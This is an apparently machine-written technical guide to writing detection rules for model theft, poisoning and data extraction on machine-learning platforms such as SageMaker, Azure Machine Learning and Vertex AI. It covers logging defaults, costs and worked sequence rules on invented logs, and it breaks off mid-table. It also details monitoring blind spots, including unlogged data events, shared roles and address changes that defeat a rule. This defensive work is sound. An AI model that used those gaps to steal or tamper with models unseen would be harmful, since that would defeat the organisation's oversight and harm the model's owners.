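# Detection rules for attacks on machine-learning platforms: catching model theft, poisoning and data extraction

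## What machine-learning platforms hold and how a detection rule works

An MLOps (machine learning operations) platform is a service that an organisation uses to prepare data and to train, store, deploy and monitor machine-learning models. Large cloud companies offer Azure Machine Learning, Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI, and MLflow is an open-source alternative. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2015, when companies wanted to close the gap between building a model in isolation and putting it to use. Doing so meant bringing together data, code, models and computing power, so a single login can now reach all of them.

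Someone who steals a login to a machine-learning platform can copy a company's models or training data, or tamper with either. The platform and the storage behind it can log what each account does. Defenders check those logs with detection rules, which are saved searches that raise an alert when log entries meet a stated condition.

Public work on detection rules for these platforms is recent. In January 2025, Brett Hawkins and Chris Thompson of X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems with permission, published *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*. It describes what an attacker with stolen credentials can do on Azure Machine Learning, Vertex AI and the smaller BigML. Hawkins and Thompson reported a lack of public rules for detecting such misuse, offered guidance on writing some, and released MLOKit, a tool that simulates the attacks. Hawkins's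 follow-up, *Becoming the trainer*, added SageMaker and MLflow, with further rules.

In the slides for that second project, IBM's *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), Hawkins introduces himself as an offensive specialist and lists "Detection Engineer" among the things he is not. This matters a little for how to read his rules, because someone who breaks into platforms for a living knows which events an attack leaves behind but may not know how often ordinary staff produce the same events. Each organisation has to measure that from its own logs.

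### The parts of a platform, and what an intruder can do at each

Suppose a bank trains a model to flag fraudulent card payments.

The bank starts with a dataset of several years of past payments, each labeled by whether it turned out to be fraud. It keeps the dataset in cloud storage or in a data lake, a large store for raw data from many of its systems. **Data extraction** is copying training datasets from the platform or its storage. At the bank, an attacker would get customers' financial records. Hawkins and Thompson also mention health records, and the passwords that can turn up in a coding assistant's training data. **Data poisoning** is altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. If enough fraudulent payments of one type are labeled "honest", the next version of the bank's model may let payments of that type through.

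A data scientist explores the data and writes the training code in a notebook, a browser document that combines code with its results (Jupyter is the usual software). Notebooks can also contain credentials. Hawkins describes a case in which a notebook on Azure Machine Learning held the credentials for an MLflow server in plain text, so someone who logged in to the first platform could also get into the second.

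Training needs more power than a laptop has, so the notebook runs its code on cloud machines that the bank starts on demand. An intruder on one of these machines may find the training code, some of the data, and credentials for the data lake or the MLflow server. An intruder who can change the training code or a machine's startup script can run his own commands on that machine.

A **model artifact** is any file that training produces, such as the weights (the numbers the model has learned) or a packaged model. Artifacts go into artifact storage, which on SageMaker is S3, Amazon's general file store. **Model theft** is copying a model's artifacts from the platform or its storage. The thief saves the cost of training and can study the bank's model at leisure to find frauds it misses.

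**Model poisoning** is replacing or altering a stored model's artifacts. The poisoned model might misclassify certain payments. A poisoned artifact can also give the intruder control of the machine that loads it, because some file formats, such as Python's pickle, allow a file to run commands when a program loads it.

The **model registry** is a catalogue of an organisation's models and versions that points to their artifacts. It typically contains the best-performing models from training, as Hawkins points out, so an intruder who reads it learns which files are worth targeting. An intruder with write access could register a tampered file as a new version.

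Finally, the bank deploys a version of the model to an endpoint, an address where its payment software sends each transaction and gets back a score. Someone who controls the endpoint can read live transactions, swap the model, or use credentials on the machine that hosts it to move further into the bank's cloud account.

Hawkins and Thompson call the copying of model files "model extraction". In academic papers, that phrase usually refers to **query-based model extraction**, in which the attacker sends a model many inputs, records the answers and trains an imitation on them, without touching a file. Model theft shows up as file downloads from storage and imitation as a stream of requests to the endpoint, so a rule for the first will not catch the second. "Data extraction" also has two meanings. On a platform it means copying the dataset itself, but researchers who study language models often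 use it for recovering memorised training text from a model's answers.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that gives defenders a common set of names. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker pursues at different stages, and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* puts the number of techniques beneath them at 101, with 77 sub-techniques, as of August 2026. Five of the techniques cover most of what the bank has to fear:

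- Valid Accounts, for entry with someone's existing credentials
- AI Artifact Collection, for gathering models and datasets
- Exfiltration via Cyber Means, for getting them out
- Training Data Poisoning
- Manipulate AI Model

The entry called Extract AI Model, by contrast, describes imitating a model by querying it. MITRE rates all five listed techniques "Realized", meaning that attackers have used them in real incidents. The rating covers AI systems of every kind, though, so it does not show how often attackers have stolen from MLOps platforms. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so a team that labels its rules with ATLAS names should record which version it used.

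### Why a valid login hides the attack

The attacker in these attacks has a working login, and may be an outsider who obtained someone's credentials or an employee who already had them. Hawkins and Thompson report that outsiders commonly find credentials on file shares, intranet sites and workstations, or persuade people to hand them over.

Public code repositories are another source. CloudSEK's *AI Infrastructure as a Strategic Target in Modern Cyber Conflict* (2026) describes the security vendor's three-day crawl for leaked logins and open platforms. The crawl confirmed more than 100 exposed credentials and more than 80 deployments that anyone on the internet could reach, some with no login. A security vendor has an interest in large numbers, and these counts don't show how many of the exposed systems were broken into. The evidence of actual attacks is thinner. Hawkins and Thompson call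 attackers "likely motivated" to go after these platforms, and the scenarios Hawkins describes come from authorised exercises for clients.

Still, the exercises show how little access an attacker needs. Hawkins stole a model from SageMaker with read-only access to the platform and its storage. To poison the model, he also needed write access to the storage, but read-only access to SageMaker itself was still enough. Many data scientists have at least this much access because their jobs require it. Security teams traditionally watch for signs such as exploited software flaws and "access denied" errors, but an intruder who stays within these permissions exploits no flaw and need not trigger any such errors.

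The remaining log entries record permitted actions. An employee who downloads a model to test it and a thief who downloads it to keep it can leave entries that are identical in every field. The same problem occurs in ATT&CK, MITRE's older and broader catalogue of attacks on computer systems. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls an ATT&CK technique ambiguous when its observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. An earlier post, *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), gives the example of looking up a system's network configuration, which intruders do during their campaigns but which is not malicious in itself. Defenders do not typically build detections on such actions.

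*Context to Determine Intent*, a guide from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE research group behind both posts, recommends adding context. Some context comes from outside the network, such as knowledge of likely attacks. Some comes from the chain of actions around the one in question, and some from how a person carried it out. Nearly all of a rule-writer's work on an MLOps platform involves adding one of these kinds of context to a log entry that means little alone.

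### From one log entry to an alert

Here is what an entry for a download at the bank might contain. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identity | d.moreau, a data scientist |
| Source address | 203.0.113.40 |
| Action | Download a file |
| Object | Weights of the fraud model, version 7 |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 02:17 |

Nothing here is wrong in itself, and Moreau may be working late. A rule based on the action alone would fire every time anyone at the bank fetched a model, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

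A narrower version of the rule could fire when one identity, from one source address, lists the models in the registry, opens the description of one of them and downloads files from artifact storage, all within 24 hours. The **condition** is that all three actions come from the same identity and address. The **time window** is 24 hours. Hawkins's rule for model theft on SageMaker has the same general structure and the same window.

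When the entries meet the condition, the system sends an analyst an **alert** listing the account, address, model and times. The alert is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove an attack, because a new colleague who browses the catalogue and copies the fraud model on her first day will also trigger it. The analyst has to call Moreau or check whether she has logged in from that address before.

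Each part of the rule involves a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. A 24-hour window misses an intruder who lists the models on Monday and downloads one on Thursday. A week-long window would catch him, but it would also flag many employees who did the same three things in their ordinary work. Matching on the source address reduces chance matches between unrelated sessions, but it misses an attacker who changes address halfway through.

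The three actions may also end up in different logs, since the registry and the storage are often separate services. To match them, the bank needs both logs in one place. A **SIEM** (security information and event management) system collects logs centrally and runs detection rules on them, so its rules can use only the logs that reach it.

Two numbers describe how well a rule works. **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real attacks, and **recall** is the share of attacks that raise an alert:

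precision = real attacks among the alerts / all alerts

recall = attacks that raised an alert / all attacks

Suppose the bank's rule raises 60 alerts in a year, each for a separate incident, and three of them are real thefts. Precision is 3/60, or 5%. If four thefts took place that year, recall is 3/4, or 75%. If the bank widens the window to a week, the rule also catches the fourth theft but raises 200 more false alarms. Recall rises to 100%, while precision falls to 4/261, about 1.5%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the model is worth and how many analysts the bank employs.

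The bank can calculate its precision by investigating every alert, but it cannot calculate its recall, because it does not know how many thefts raised no alert. Simulated attacks partly solve this problem, since the people who run them know how many they carried out. However, a simulated thief may behave quite differently from a real one.

### Three ways to write a rule

The bank's rule is a **sequence rule**, which fires when one identity performs a given set of actions within a time window. To write one, a defender needs to know what the attack looks like in the logs. Research such as X-Force Red's provides this information for several platforms.

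A **baseline rule** fires when activity departs from what a user, role or system normally does, so it doesn't need a description of the attack. If Moreau normally downloads two models a month and downloads forty tonight, the rule fires regardless of the steps that came before. The rule requires a record of normal activity, which is hard to establish for data scientists because their work changes from one project to the next.

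An **integrity rule** fires when something happens that should never happen. For example, when the bank approves a version of a model, it can record the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. If the file at the endpoint later has a different hash, somebody has altered or replaced it, however normal the account's behaviour looked. This works well against model poisoning, but it doesn't catch a thief who only copies the file, because copying leaves the hash unchanged.

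Defenders combine all three but disagree about which to work on first. The answer depends heavily on which events the platform logs.

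## The logs a rule needs

Cloud platforms produce two relevant types of log entry. A **management event** records an action on a resource's settings or description, such as listing models. A **data event** records reading or writing the resource's content, such as downloading a file from storage. In the bank's rule for model theft, listing the models and opening a description produce management events, and the download produces a data event.

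The rule needs both management events, which show someone looking up the fraud model, and data events, which show a file leaving storage. A training job also produces data events when it reads its input, often thousands a day.

Platforms tend to leave data events off by default, because there are so many and the customer pays to store them. If the bank has never changed its settings, it may have a full record of who browsed the catalogue but no record of who downloaded the model.

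### Amazon SageMaker and S3

CloudTrail is the logging service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS, it is active from the moment a customer opens an account, and by default it logs all management operations in AWS's SageMaker service. These include listing and describing models, creating an endpoint and changing a notebook's startup script. Each entry records the caller's identity, the source address, the time and details of the request, such as the model's name.

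CloudTrail provides a free 90-day history of management events. A customer who wants a longer record creates a **trail**, which delivers log files to an S3 bucket (S3's top-level container for files). The trail should cover every AWS region, because a single-region trail misses an intruder's activity in other regions.

AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains that, by default, CloudTrail logs actions on an S3 bucket, such as creating it or changing its access policy, but not requests for the files inside. Downloading a file (GetObject) and uploading one (PutObject) are data events. A trail records these only after the customer selects them, as AWS's *Logging data events* confirms, and they never appear in the free history.

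This default disables the best-known public rule for SageMaker, Hawkins's query for model theft. The query looks for four events from one identity and address: ListModels, DescribeModel, GetBucketVersioning and GetObject. CloudTrail records all of them except GetObject by default, so the rule can never fire. The query returns an empty result without an error, just as it would if no theft had occurred. Hawkins's rule for malicious notebook startup scripts uses only SageMaker management events, so it works on default settings.

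Once the bank turns on data events for S3, each log entry contains the account or role, the source address, the bucket and the file's name. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* notes that some download entries also include the number of bytes sent. This number is useful in rules that detect unusual volumes. The matching field for uploads is zero, so it can't be used to measure how much someone wrote.

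The same guide gives the usual delay as up to five minutes but does not guarantee it, and entries within a log file are in no particular order. A sequence rule should therefore sort events by their own timestamps and wait a few minutes before treating a time window as complete.

CloudTrail also logs access from outside the bank's account. If someone uses a different AWS account to read the bank's bucket, AWS delivers the log entry to both accounts, as long as the bank has turned on data events.

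Requests to a SageMaker endpoint are data events too, so CloudTrail does not log them by default. If the bank turns this logging on, it can count each account's requests, which helps detect query-based model extraction. But the log entries omit the inputs, so the bank cannot tell from CloudTrail whether someone is sending real transactions or inputs designed to map the model's behaviour.

### Azure Machine Learning and its storage

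Azure Machine Learning generates logs automatically, but according to Microsoft's monitoring guide, customers must route them to Azure Monitor, Microsoft's log service, before they can save or query them. A **diagnostic setting** specifies which categories of log to keep and where to send them. To check for one, according to the security vendor Trend Micro, an administrator opens the workspace (the area that holds one team's models, data and jobs) and looks for an entry in "Diagnostic settings" under "Monitoring". If there isn't one, the logs aren't being saved.

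With a diagnostic setting in place, the workspace fills several tables:

- **AmlModelsEvent** gets an entry whenever someone reads, creates or deletes a model. Microsoft's *AmlModelsEvent* lists columns for the model's name and for the user or application responsible.
- **AmlDataSetEvent** covers datasets. Microsoft's reference page gives it columns for the dataset's ID and name and for the identity.
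- **AmlDataStoreEvent** covers datastores, which are saved connections between a workspace and a storage account. An intruder who reads one learns where the files are.

The logging setting lists reads and changes as separate categories, and a rule that detects model theft needs the read entries. If an administrator selects only the change categories, the log will show when someone creates or deletes a model but not when someone views one.

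All three tables record activity in the workspace's catalogue. Azure keeps the files in blob storage and logs reads and writes there in a fourth table, **StorageBlobLogs**, as GetBlob and PutBlob operations. The storage account has its own diagnostic setting, so turning on logging for the workspace doesn't turn it on for the files. Hawkins's rule for model poisoning on Azure combines storage entries with model and datastore entries, so it needs both settings.

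Some organisations also use an Azure Machine Learning registry, which shares models among workspaces. Microsoft lists separate read and write logs for these registries, and each entry includes the user and the asset's name and version. If the bank moves its fraud model from a workspace to a shared registry, it needs another diagnostic setting there. A rule that searches only AmlModelsEvent will miss the registry's entries.

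The sample query in Microsoft's *Queries for the AmlModelsEvent table* lists who accessed which model, but it discards every entry with a blank user name. Since the identity can be an application, that filter may remove the activity of automated accounts, including any by an intruder who has stolen an application's credentials.

### Google Vertex AI and Cloud Storage

Google Cloud always keeps **Admin Activity** audit logs, which record changes to resources, such as deleting a model. It records reads in **Data Access** audit logs, which have long been off by default for almost every service. The main exception is BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

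Google's "data access" category is wider than AWS's "data events" because it includes reading a resource's settings or description as well as its content. An intruder may therefore be able to list the models in Vertex AI on a default Google project without leaving a log entry, whereas CloudTrail would record the same step on SageMaker.

The bank has to turn on Data Access logs separately for Vertex AI and Cloud Storage. Each service has options for logging reads of settings, reads of data and writes of data. A theft rule needs both kinds of read, and a poisoning rule also needs the writes. Administrators can exempt particular accounts from these logs, and an exempt account that many training jobs use would be a good target for an attacker. The list of exemptions is therefore worth checking before the bank relies on a rule.

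### MLflow and BigML

An organisation can run MLflow on its own server, so what MLflow logs depends on how someone started it. Hawkins gives startup options for gunicorn, the web server that MLflow ran on when he wrote his guidance. These options make gunicorn write every request to a file called access.log, which the organisation then sends to its SIEM. Searching the model registry and downloading an artifact involve requests to different addresses, so a theft rule can use this one log to detect both.

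Recent MLflow releases have moved from gunicorn towards uvicorn, a web server with its own logging options, though gunicorn remains available. A defender should check which server the installation runs, download a test artifact and confirm that a new line appears in the log.

An access log contains less than a cloud audit log. It has the time, the source address and the requested URL, but it has a user name only if the server requires a login and the log format includes the name. It may also not record a download at all. Some installations give the user a location in S3 or similar storage, and the user's software fetches the file directly from there, so only the storage log shows the download.

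BigML is a hosted service, so a customer depends on the activity records the company makes available. Before storing a valuable model there, the bank should ask BigML for sample log entries for a model download and check that they include the user and the model. Without such entries, the bank would have only its own network logs, which miss a thief who uses a stolen key from outside its network.

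The table lists the defaults. An entry in the last column means the log identifies the model or file, not that it contains a copy of the content.

| Action | Log | On by default? | Identity recorded | Object recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List or describe a SageMaker model | CloudTrail management events | Yes, for 90 days | User or role | Model name, when describing one |
| Read or write a file in S3 | CloudTrail data events | No | User or role | Bucket and file name |
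| Query a SageMaker endpoint | CloudTrail data events | No | User or role | Endpoint, without the input |
| Read, create or delete an Azure model | AmlModelsEvent | No | User or application | Model name |
| Access an Azure dataset | AmlDataSetEvent | No | User or application | Dataset ID and name |
| Access an Azure datastore | AmlDataStoreEvent | No | User or application | Datastore name |
| Read or write in a shared Azure registry | Registry read and write logs | No | User | Asset name and version |
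| Read or write a file in Azure storage | StorageBlobLogs | No | User, unless the request uses a shared key | File address |
| List or read a Vertex AI model | Data Access audit logs | No; check the project | Account | Model |
| Read or write a file in Cloud Storage | Data Access audit logs | No; check the project | Account | Bucket and file name |
| Search models or download through MLflow | Web server access log | No; set at startup | Source address, sometimes a user name | Address of the request |

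### Finding the person behind a shared role

A log entry often identifies a role rather than a person. On SageMaker, data scientists commonly work in Studio, a browser workspace for notebooks. A notebook in Studio reaches other services through an **execution role**, a set of permissions that the notebook takes on when it makes a request. Many people can share one role. AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* warns that the log then lists only the role, so an analyst cannot tell which person opened a file.

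Sharing a role causes false alarms as well as difficult investigations. Suppose ten people on the bank's fraud team share a role. On Tuesday morning Moreau lists the models, a colleague opens the description of one, and another colleague downloads a different one for testing. A rule that groups events by role attributes all three actions to one identity and raises an alert. Hawkins's rules also require the events to come from a single source address, but this may not separate the three colleagues, since companies often send traffic from many notebooks through one address.

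The simplest remedy is to give each person a separate execution role. The ordinary identity field then distinguishes them, and existing rules need no changes. However, the bank must create and manage a role for every employee.

If the bank keeps a shared role, the solution depends on its version of Studio. In the older version, Studio Classic, the bank can turn on **sourceIdentity**, a field that is off by default and adds the user's profile name to each log entry. AWS's *Turn on sourceIdentity in CloudTrail logs for SageMaker AI Studio Classic* tells administrators to stop every running application in the domain (the group of users who share Studio's settings), change the domain's identity setting to the user profile name, and allow the execution roles to accept the field. A role without that permission cannot create training jobs, so the bank should try the change on a test domain first.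 Users must not have permission to update the domain, because they could then turn the field off.

SourceIdentity also covers training and processing jobs that a user starts from a notebook. Red Canary, a security vendor, points out that the field stays with a user who switches roles, unlike other identity fields on AWS. The field is missing from requests made in a shared space, where several people work in the same environment, and from requests in sessions that began outside the execution role.

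AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation* (2025) announced a different method for the current version of Studio. When this feature is on, CloudTrail records the ID of the person who started the session or job in a field called **onBehalfOf**. According to AWS's *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio*, the feature works only in domains where staff log in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's central sign-on service. A domain that uses another login method cannot switch, so the bank might have to build a new one. The SIEM also needs a copy of the staff directory to turn the ID, a long string of characters, into a name.

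Moving from SageMaker Studio Classic to the newer Studio can remove the user's identity from the logs without anyone noticing. In a question on AWS's support forum, AWS re:Post, titled *using sourceIdentity in new Sagemaker studio instead of Sagemaker classic*, a developer reported that sourceIdentity disappeared from CloudTrail after the move. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but a team can check it in a few minutes by having a data scientist download a test file from a notebook and an analyst check whether the CloudTrail entry identifies that person.

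A rule can then choose the most specific identity in each entry:

1. Use the ID in onBehalfOf if there is one.
2. Otherwise, use sourceIdentity.
3. Otherwise, use the ordinary user or role.

Azure's storage logs have a similar problem. When users sign in with their own accounts to read a file, StorageBlobLogs can include their names. Requests that use the storage account's key, or a link signed with it, carry no user name. A datastore can contain that key, in which case everyone who uses the datastore looks the same in the storage log. The bank can avoid this by setting its datastores to use each person's own login.

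### What data events cost

In July 2026, AWS charged $0.10 for every 100,000 data events that a trail delivered to S3, with no free allowance. The first copy of management events was free. The cost of data events is therefore:

cost = number of events / 100,000 × $0.10

Suppose the bank's training bucket contains 50,000 files of past payments, and 20 training runs a day each read every file once. That makes 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 data events a day, which cost $1. Reads by people add very little to the total.

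The number of files affects log volume far more than their size does. If the bank stored the same data as 5 million small files, the same 20 runs would produce 100 million events a day. A bucket for finished models, which people and deployment systems might read 500 times a day, costs almost nothing to log. All these volumes are invented, and a month is counted as 30 days.

| Bucket | Data events a day | Cost a day | Cost a month |
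|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models | 500 | $0.0005 | $0.015 |
| Training data in 50,000 files | 1,000,000 | $1 | $30 |
| The same data in 5 million files | 100,000,000 | $100 | $3,000 |

These figures leave out storage and the SIEM, which may charge by volume. AWS's own log service, CloudWatch, for example, costs $0.75 per gigabyte for delivery and ingestion together. If each entry is two kilobytes, a million entries a day come to just under two gigabytes and cost about $1.40. Microsoft notes that ingesting and storing Azure resource logs also cost money.

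The bank can log all its buckets or only those it lists, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*, which warns that a busy bucket can quickly generate thousands of logs. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security advice, recommends logging data events for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data, which for the bank means the buckets with models and training datasets. Logging the models costs a cent or two a month, so cost is no reason to leave them out.

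A list of buckets goes out of date, though. When a project creates a new bucket for its models, the bucket isn't logged until someone adds it to the list. The bank could avoid this by requiring projects to keep all models in one bucket, or by checking the list whenever the model registry points to a new location.

The bank can reduce the cost further by filtering out HeadObject, a frequent request that fetches a file's description without its content. It can also exclude the role that training jobs use, which would remove nearly all of the million daily events in the example, but this is safe only if people never use that role. If notebooks share it, the filter also removes every download that a person makes from a notebook, and an intruder who takes over a notebook can copy the whole dataset without being logged. The bank should give training jobs their own role before it excludes anything.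 Even then, an intruder who gains control of a training job could read files without leaving a log entry.

### Running SQL rules after the CloudTrail Lake change

Hawkins wrote his SageMaker rules as SQL queries over CloudTrail events. Such queries can run in CloudTrail Lake, a service that stores events and lets customers search them. AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* reports that AWS closed the service to new customers from 31 May 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS will supply only critical bug fixes and security updates.

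Existing customers should check whether their event store covers their whole AWS organisation. If the bank's does, Lake will include any account the bank adds later. If the bank has event stores only for individual accounts, Lake will not take in events from a machine-learning team's new account, and the rules will not cover that account until the bank creates an organisation-wide store or moves to another service.

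The closure doesn't change the events or fields that CloudTrail trails deliver, so a rule's logic stays valid and only its query may need rewriting. A new customer has two main options within AWS.

One option is Athena, which runs SQL directly on the log files that a trail puts in S3. AWS's *Example CloudTrail log queries* includes a search for GetObject requests, so Athena can cover the download in a theft rule. The bank first has to define a table that matches the log format. In the layout that AWS's guide to S3 audit logging recommends, every query must specify an account and a region, and must extract file names from a block of text. Athena also needs a scheduler to run the rule regularly and something to send the alert.

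The other is CloudWatch, the replacement that AWS recommends. It has built-in alerts, but it does not support nested SQL, in which one query works on the results of another. Defenders may therefore have to restructure sequence rules that use nesting to collect each identity's actions and then test whether the full set is present. They also have to activate CloudWatch separately in each region.

Customers who move from Lake can import their old events into CloudWatch, except those from before 2023. AWS advises them to import a small sample first, test their queries on it, and run both services for at least a day. They pay for events twice during the overlap. The useful test for a detection rule is to simulate a theft during the overlap and confirm that both versions of the query find it.

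## Matching the sequence of events in model and dataset theft

A defender can stage a model theft to see what it looks like in the logs. X-Force Red builds its rules by carrying out the attack with a test login, noting which log entries it leaves, and writing a search for that combination. Hawkins and Thompson call it critical to simulate attacks and build detections for them, and they intended MLOKit for defenders as well as attackers.

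Each action in a theft is common, but the combination is less so. Dozens of people at the bank may list the models in a week, and its deployment systems download model files all day, but far fewer accounts do both within 24 hours. A sequence rule also works as soon as the bank turns it on, because it needs no history of what each person normally does. But it matches only the sequence from the theft that someone staged, so it can miss a thief who finds the files another way and leaves different log entries.

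Hawkins published his queries in two repositories, KQL-Queries for Azure Machine Learning and CloudTrail-Queries for SageMaker. KQL is the query language for Azure's logs. The six Azure rules cover looking up, copying and poisoning, each for models and for datasets. The three SageMaker rules cover model theft, model poisoning and malicious notebook startup scripts, so SageMaker customers have to write their own dataset rules.

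### The SageMaker theft rule, run by hand

The SageMaker theft rule looks for four events:

- **ListModels** returns the names of the models in SageMaker. It shows that someone browsed the list.
- **DescribeModel** returns the details of one model, including the location of its artifact in S3. It shows which model the person was interested in.
- **GetBucketVersioning** asks whether an S3 bucket keeps old versions of its files. A thief can download a file without asking this, so the event may come from Hawkins's tool rather than from theft as such.
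- **GetObject** downloads a file from S3.

In pseudocode, the rule is short:

```
for each pair of identity and source address:
    if the pair performed, within any 24 hours,
        ListModels and DescribeModel
        and GetBucketVersioning and GetObject:
            raise an alert
```

Suppose someone has stolen Moreau's login, while a colleague, Lind, is doing ordinary work. The bank's log for the two accounts might look like this, with all values invented.

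| No. | Time | Identity | Source address | Event | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 May, 09:05 | s.lind | 198.51.100.7 | GetBucketVersioning | bank-training-data |
| 2 | 13 May, 09:06 | s.lind | 198.51.100.7 | GetObject | bank-training-data/payments-0412.csv |
| 3 | 13 May, 15:30 | s.lind | 198.51.100.7 | ListModels | |
| 4 | 13 May, 15:31 | s.lind | 198.51.100.7 | DescribeModel | fraud-v7 |
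| 5 | 14 May, 02:09 | d.moreau | 203.0.113.40 | ListModels | |
| 6 | 14 May, 02:10 | d.moreau | 203.0.113.40 | DescribeModel | fraud-v7 |
| 7 | 14 May, 02:16 | d.moreau | 203.0.113.40 | GetBucketVersioning | bank-models |
| 8 | 14 May, 02:17 | d.moreau | 203.0.113.40 | GetObject | bank-models/fraud/v7/model.tar.gz |

An analyst can run the rule by hand by sorting the entries by identity and address, then checking each group for the four events. Moreau's group contains all four within eight minutes, and Lind's contains them over six hours and 26 minutes, so the rule fires for both.

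The alert on Lind is a false positive. She downloaded a file of past payments in the morning and opened the fraud model's description in the afternoon to check a setting, but she never downloaded the model.

Hawkins reports that his query found the theft he had staged with a data scientist's account. This shows that the query matches the attack it was based on, but not how many people like Lind it would also flag. To find out, the bank can adapt AWS's template query for Athena. AWS suggests starting with which users called which operations from which addresses. Running that search for these four events over the past month would show who already makes all four calls.

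### Order, address and identity

The rule checks that all four events occurred, in any order. If it also required the download to come after the lookup, Lind's entries would no longer match.

detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a public rule with this kind of ordering for Bedrock, AWS's service for using ready-made models. The rule fires when someone with a long-term access key looks up the available models and then runs one. It searches the last 30 minutes of logs every 10 minutes. A 30-minute window would catch the thief in the bank's log but miss one who looked up the model and ran it an hour later. Developers setting up Bedrock for the first time can also cause false alarms, according to the rule's notes.

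Matching the order of events clears Lind only by luck, though. If she had checked the model in the morning and fetched the payments file in the afternoon, her entries would have been in the same order as the thief's.

Requiring the same source address makes the rule miss some attacks. Suppose the thief's connection drops after entry 6 and he downloads the file from 203.0.113.95 instead. Moreau's entries then form two groups of two, and the rule doesn't fire because neither group contains the full sequence. The bank could group by identity alone, but that would combine a person's unrelated sessions and, where people share a role, the whole team's work.

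The identity can change too. Hawkins's query groups events by **ARN**, AWS's full name for a user, role or other resource. When someone takes on a role, the ARN in the log ends with the session's name, so the query can miss a theft that spans two sessions under the same role. CloudTrail also records the role's own ARN in each entry, so the bank can group by that instead. If several people share the role, the bank should also group by a field that identifies the person, such as sourceIdentity or onBehalfOf.

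A theft rule should count only successful downloads, which it can identify by excluding S3 log entries with an error code. According to AWS, entries for failed requests include one, such as AccessDenied. The rule should also raise one alert per file rather than one per entry, because download software often fetches a large file in pieces, and each piece produces its own GetObject event.

A separate rule handles failed requests better. *Amazon Bedrock discovery attempt by long term access key*, from the monitoring company Datadog, describes one that alerts when AWS denies a request to list or describe models or training jobs. It explains that a successful lookup can lead an attacker to the S3 bucket that holds a model's data. This rule would miss Hawkins's thief, whose requests all succeed, but it is useful against an intruder still finding out what a stolen key can do.

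### Joining the model to its file

The clearest difference between Lind and the thief is the file. The thief downloaded the artifact of the model he had looked up, and Lind downloaded something else. A stricter rule can test for this directly:

```
locations = a table of every model and where its files are

for each lookup of a model:
    for each successful download by the same identity
            in the next 24 hours:
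        if the file is at that model's location:
            raise one alert with the model, the file
            and both source addresses
```

In the bank's log, Lind looked up fraud-v7 at 15:31 and downloaded nothing afterwards, so the rule raises no alert. Fetching her payments file later that day would not have raised one either, because that file is in a different bucket from the model. Moreau's account looked up fraud-v7 at 02:10 and downloaded bank-models/fraud/v7/model.tar.gz at 02:17. The table lists that file as the artifact of fraud-v7, so the rule fires.

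The stricter rule leaves out ListModels, GetBucketVersioning and the requirement that the lookup and download come from the same address. Matching the model to the file is specific enough to replace them, and a thief can no longer escape by changing address between the two steps. The bank might also be able to use a week-long window, since the rule would flag only employees who downloaded a model they had already looked up.

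The main cost is the table of locations. CloudTrail leaves out the reply to a read-only request, so a DescribeModel entry contains the model's name but not the location of its artifact. The bank can fill the table in two ways:

- **From CreateModel entries.** The request to create a model includes the artifact's location, and CloudTrail logs the request. This keeps the table up to date within minutes. However, if the bank had no trail when someone created the model, the entry disappears after 90 days.
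- **From a scheduled script.** A script can describe every model once a night and save the locations. This covers old models but misses one that someone creates and an intruder steals on the same day.

Using both closes most of the gaps. The script will look like an intruder browsing the whole list, so the bank should run it under a separate identity and exclude that identity from the lookup rules. The script doesn't need to read the model files, and if it has no permission to do so, someone who steals its credentials can't use them to download the files.

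If a model's location is a folder, the rule should match any file whose address begins with the folder's address. The rule also misses copies that the table doesn't list. If a data scientist keeps a spare copy of the fraud model in a project bucket, an intruder can take it without triggering the rule. The rule likewise misses checkpoints, the intermediate versions that a training job saves as it runs.

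Some false alarms remain. A data scientist who looks up a model and downloads it for testing takes the same steps as the thief. Automated deployments can also match the rule, because SageMaker uses an execution role to fetch a model's artifact when it sets up an endpoint. If that role also looks up the model first, each deployment will raise an alert. The bank can examine the log entries from one known deployment and exclude that role and source, as long as people don't also use the role.

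### Lookups that leave other events

Hawkins describes a theft from SageMaker's model registry, but the lookup events in his rule are for a different list of models. ListModels returns models that someone has set up with CreateModel for SageMaker to deploy. The registry stores each model version as a **model package**, which software reads with ListModelPackages and DescribeModelPackage.

An intruder who browses the registry this way never calls ListModels or DescribeModel, so Hawkins's rule won't fire. If the bank has registered version 8 of its fraud model but hasn't yet prepared it for deployment, that version may not appear in ListModels. Counting a request for a model package as a lookup and adding the packages' artifact locations to the table fixes this.

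An intruder can also locate a model through its training job. *AI in the Crosshairs*, by Verma and Bharti of Trend Micro, describes a hypothetical attack in which an intruder takes over a SageMaker notebook through a malicious add-on. From there, the intruder lists notebooks, code repositories, training jobs and endpoints but not models, yet still gains access to the model and its training data. The description of a training job includes the location of the artifact that the job produced, so the stricter rule should also treat DescribeTrainingJob as a lookup.

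An intruder can skip the lookup if he has read the model's location in a notebook or in training code, where it is often written. This leaves no sequence to match, so the bank would need a baseline rule or a restriction on who may read the file. An intruder can also copy the file to another bucket, which S3 logs as CopyObject rather than GetObject, but CopyObject is easy to add to the rule.

The table compares the two rules on these cases. It assumes that the bank has added packages and training jobs to the stricter rule.

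| What happens | Hawkins's rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
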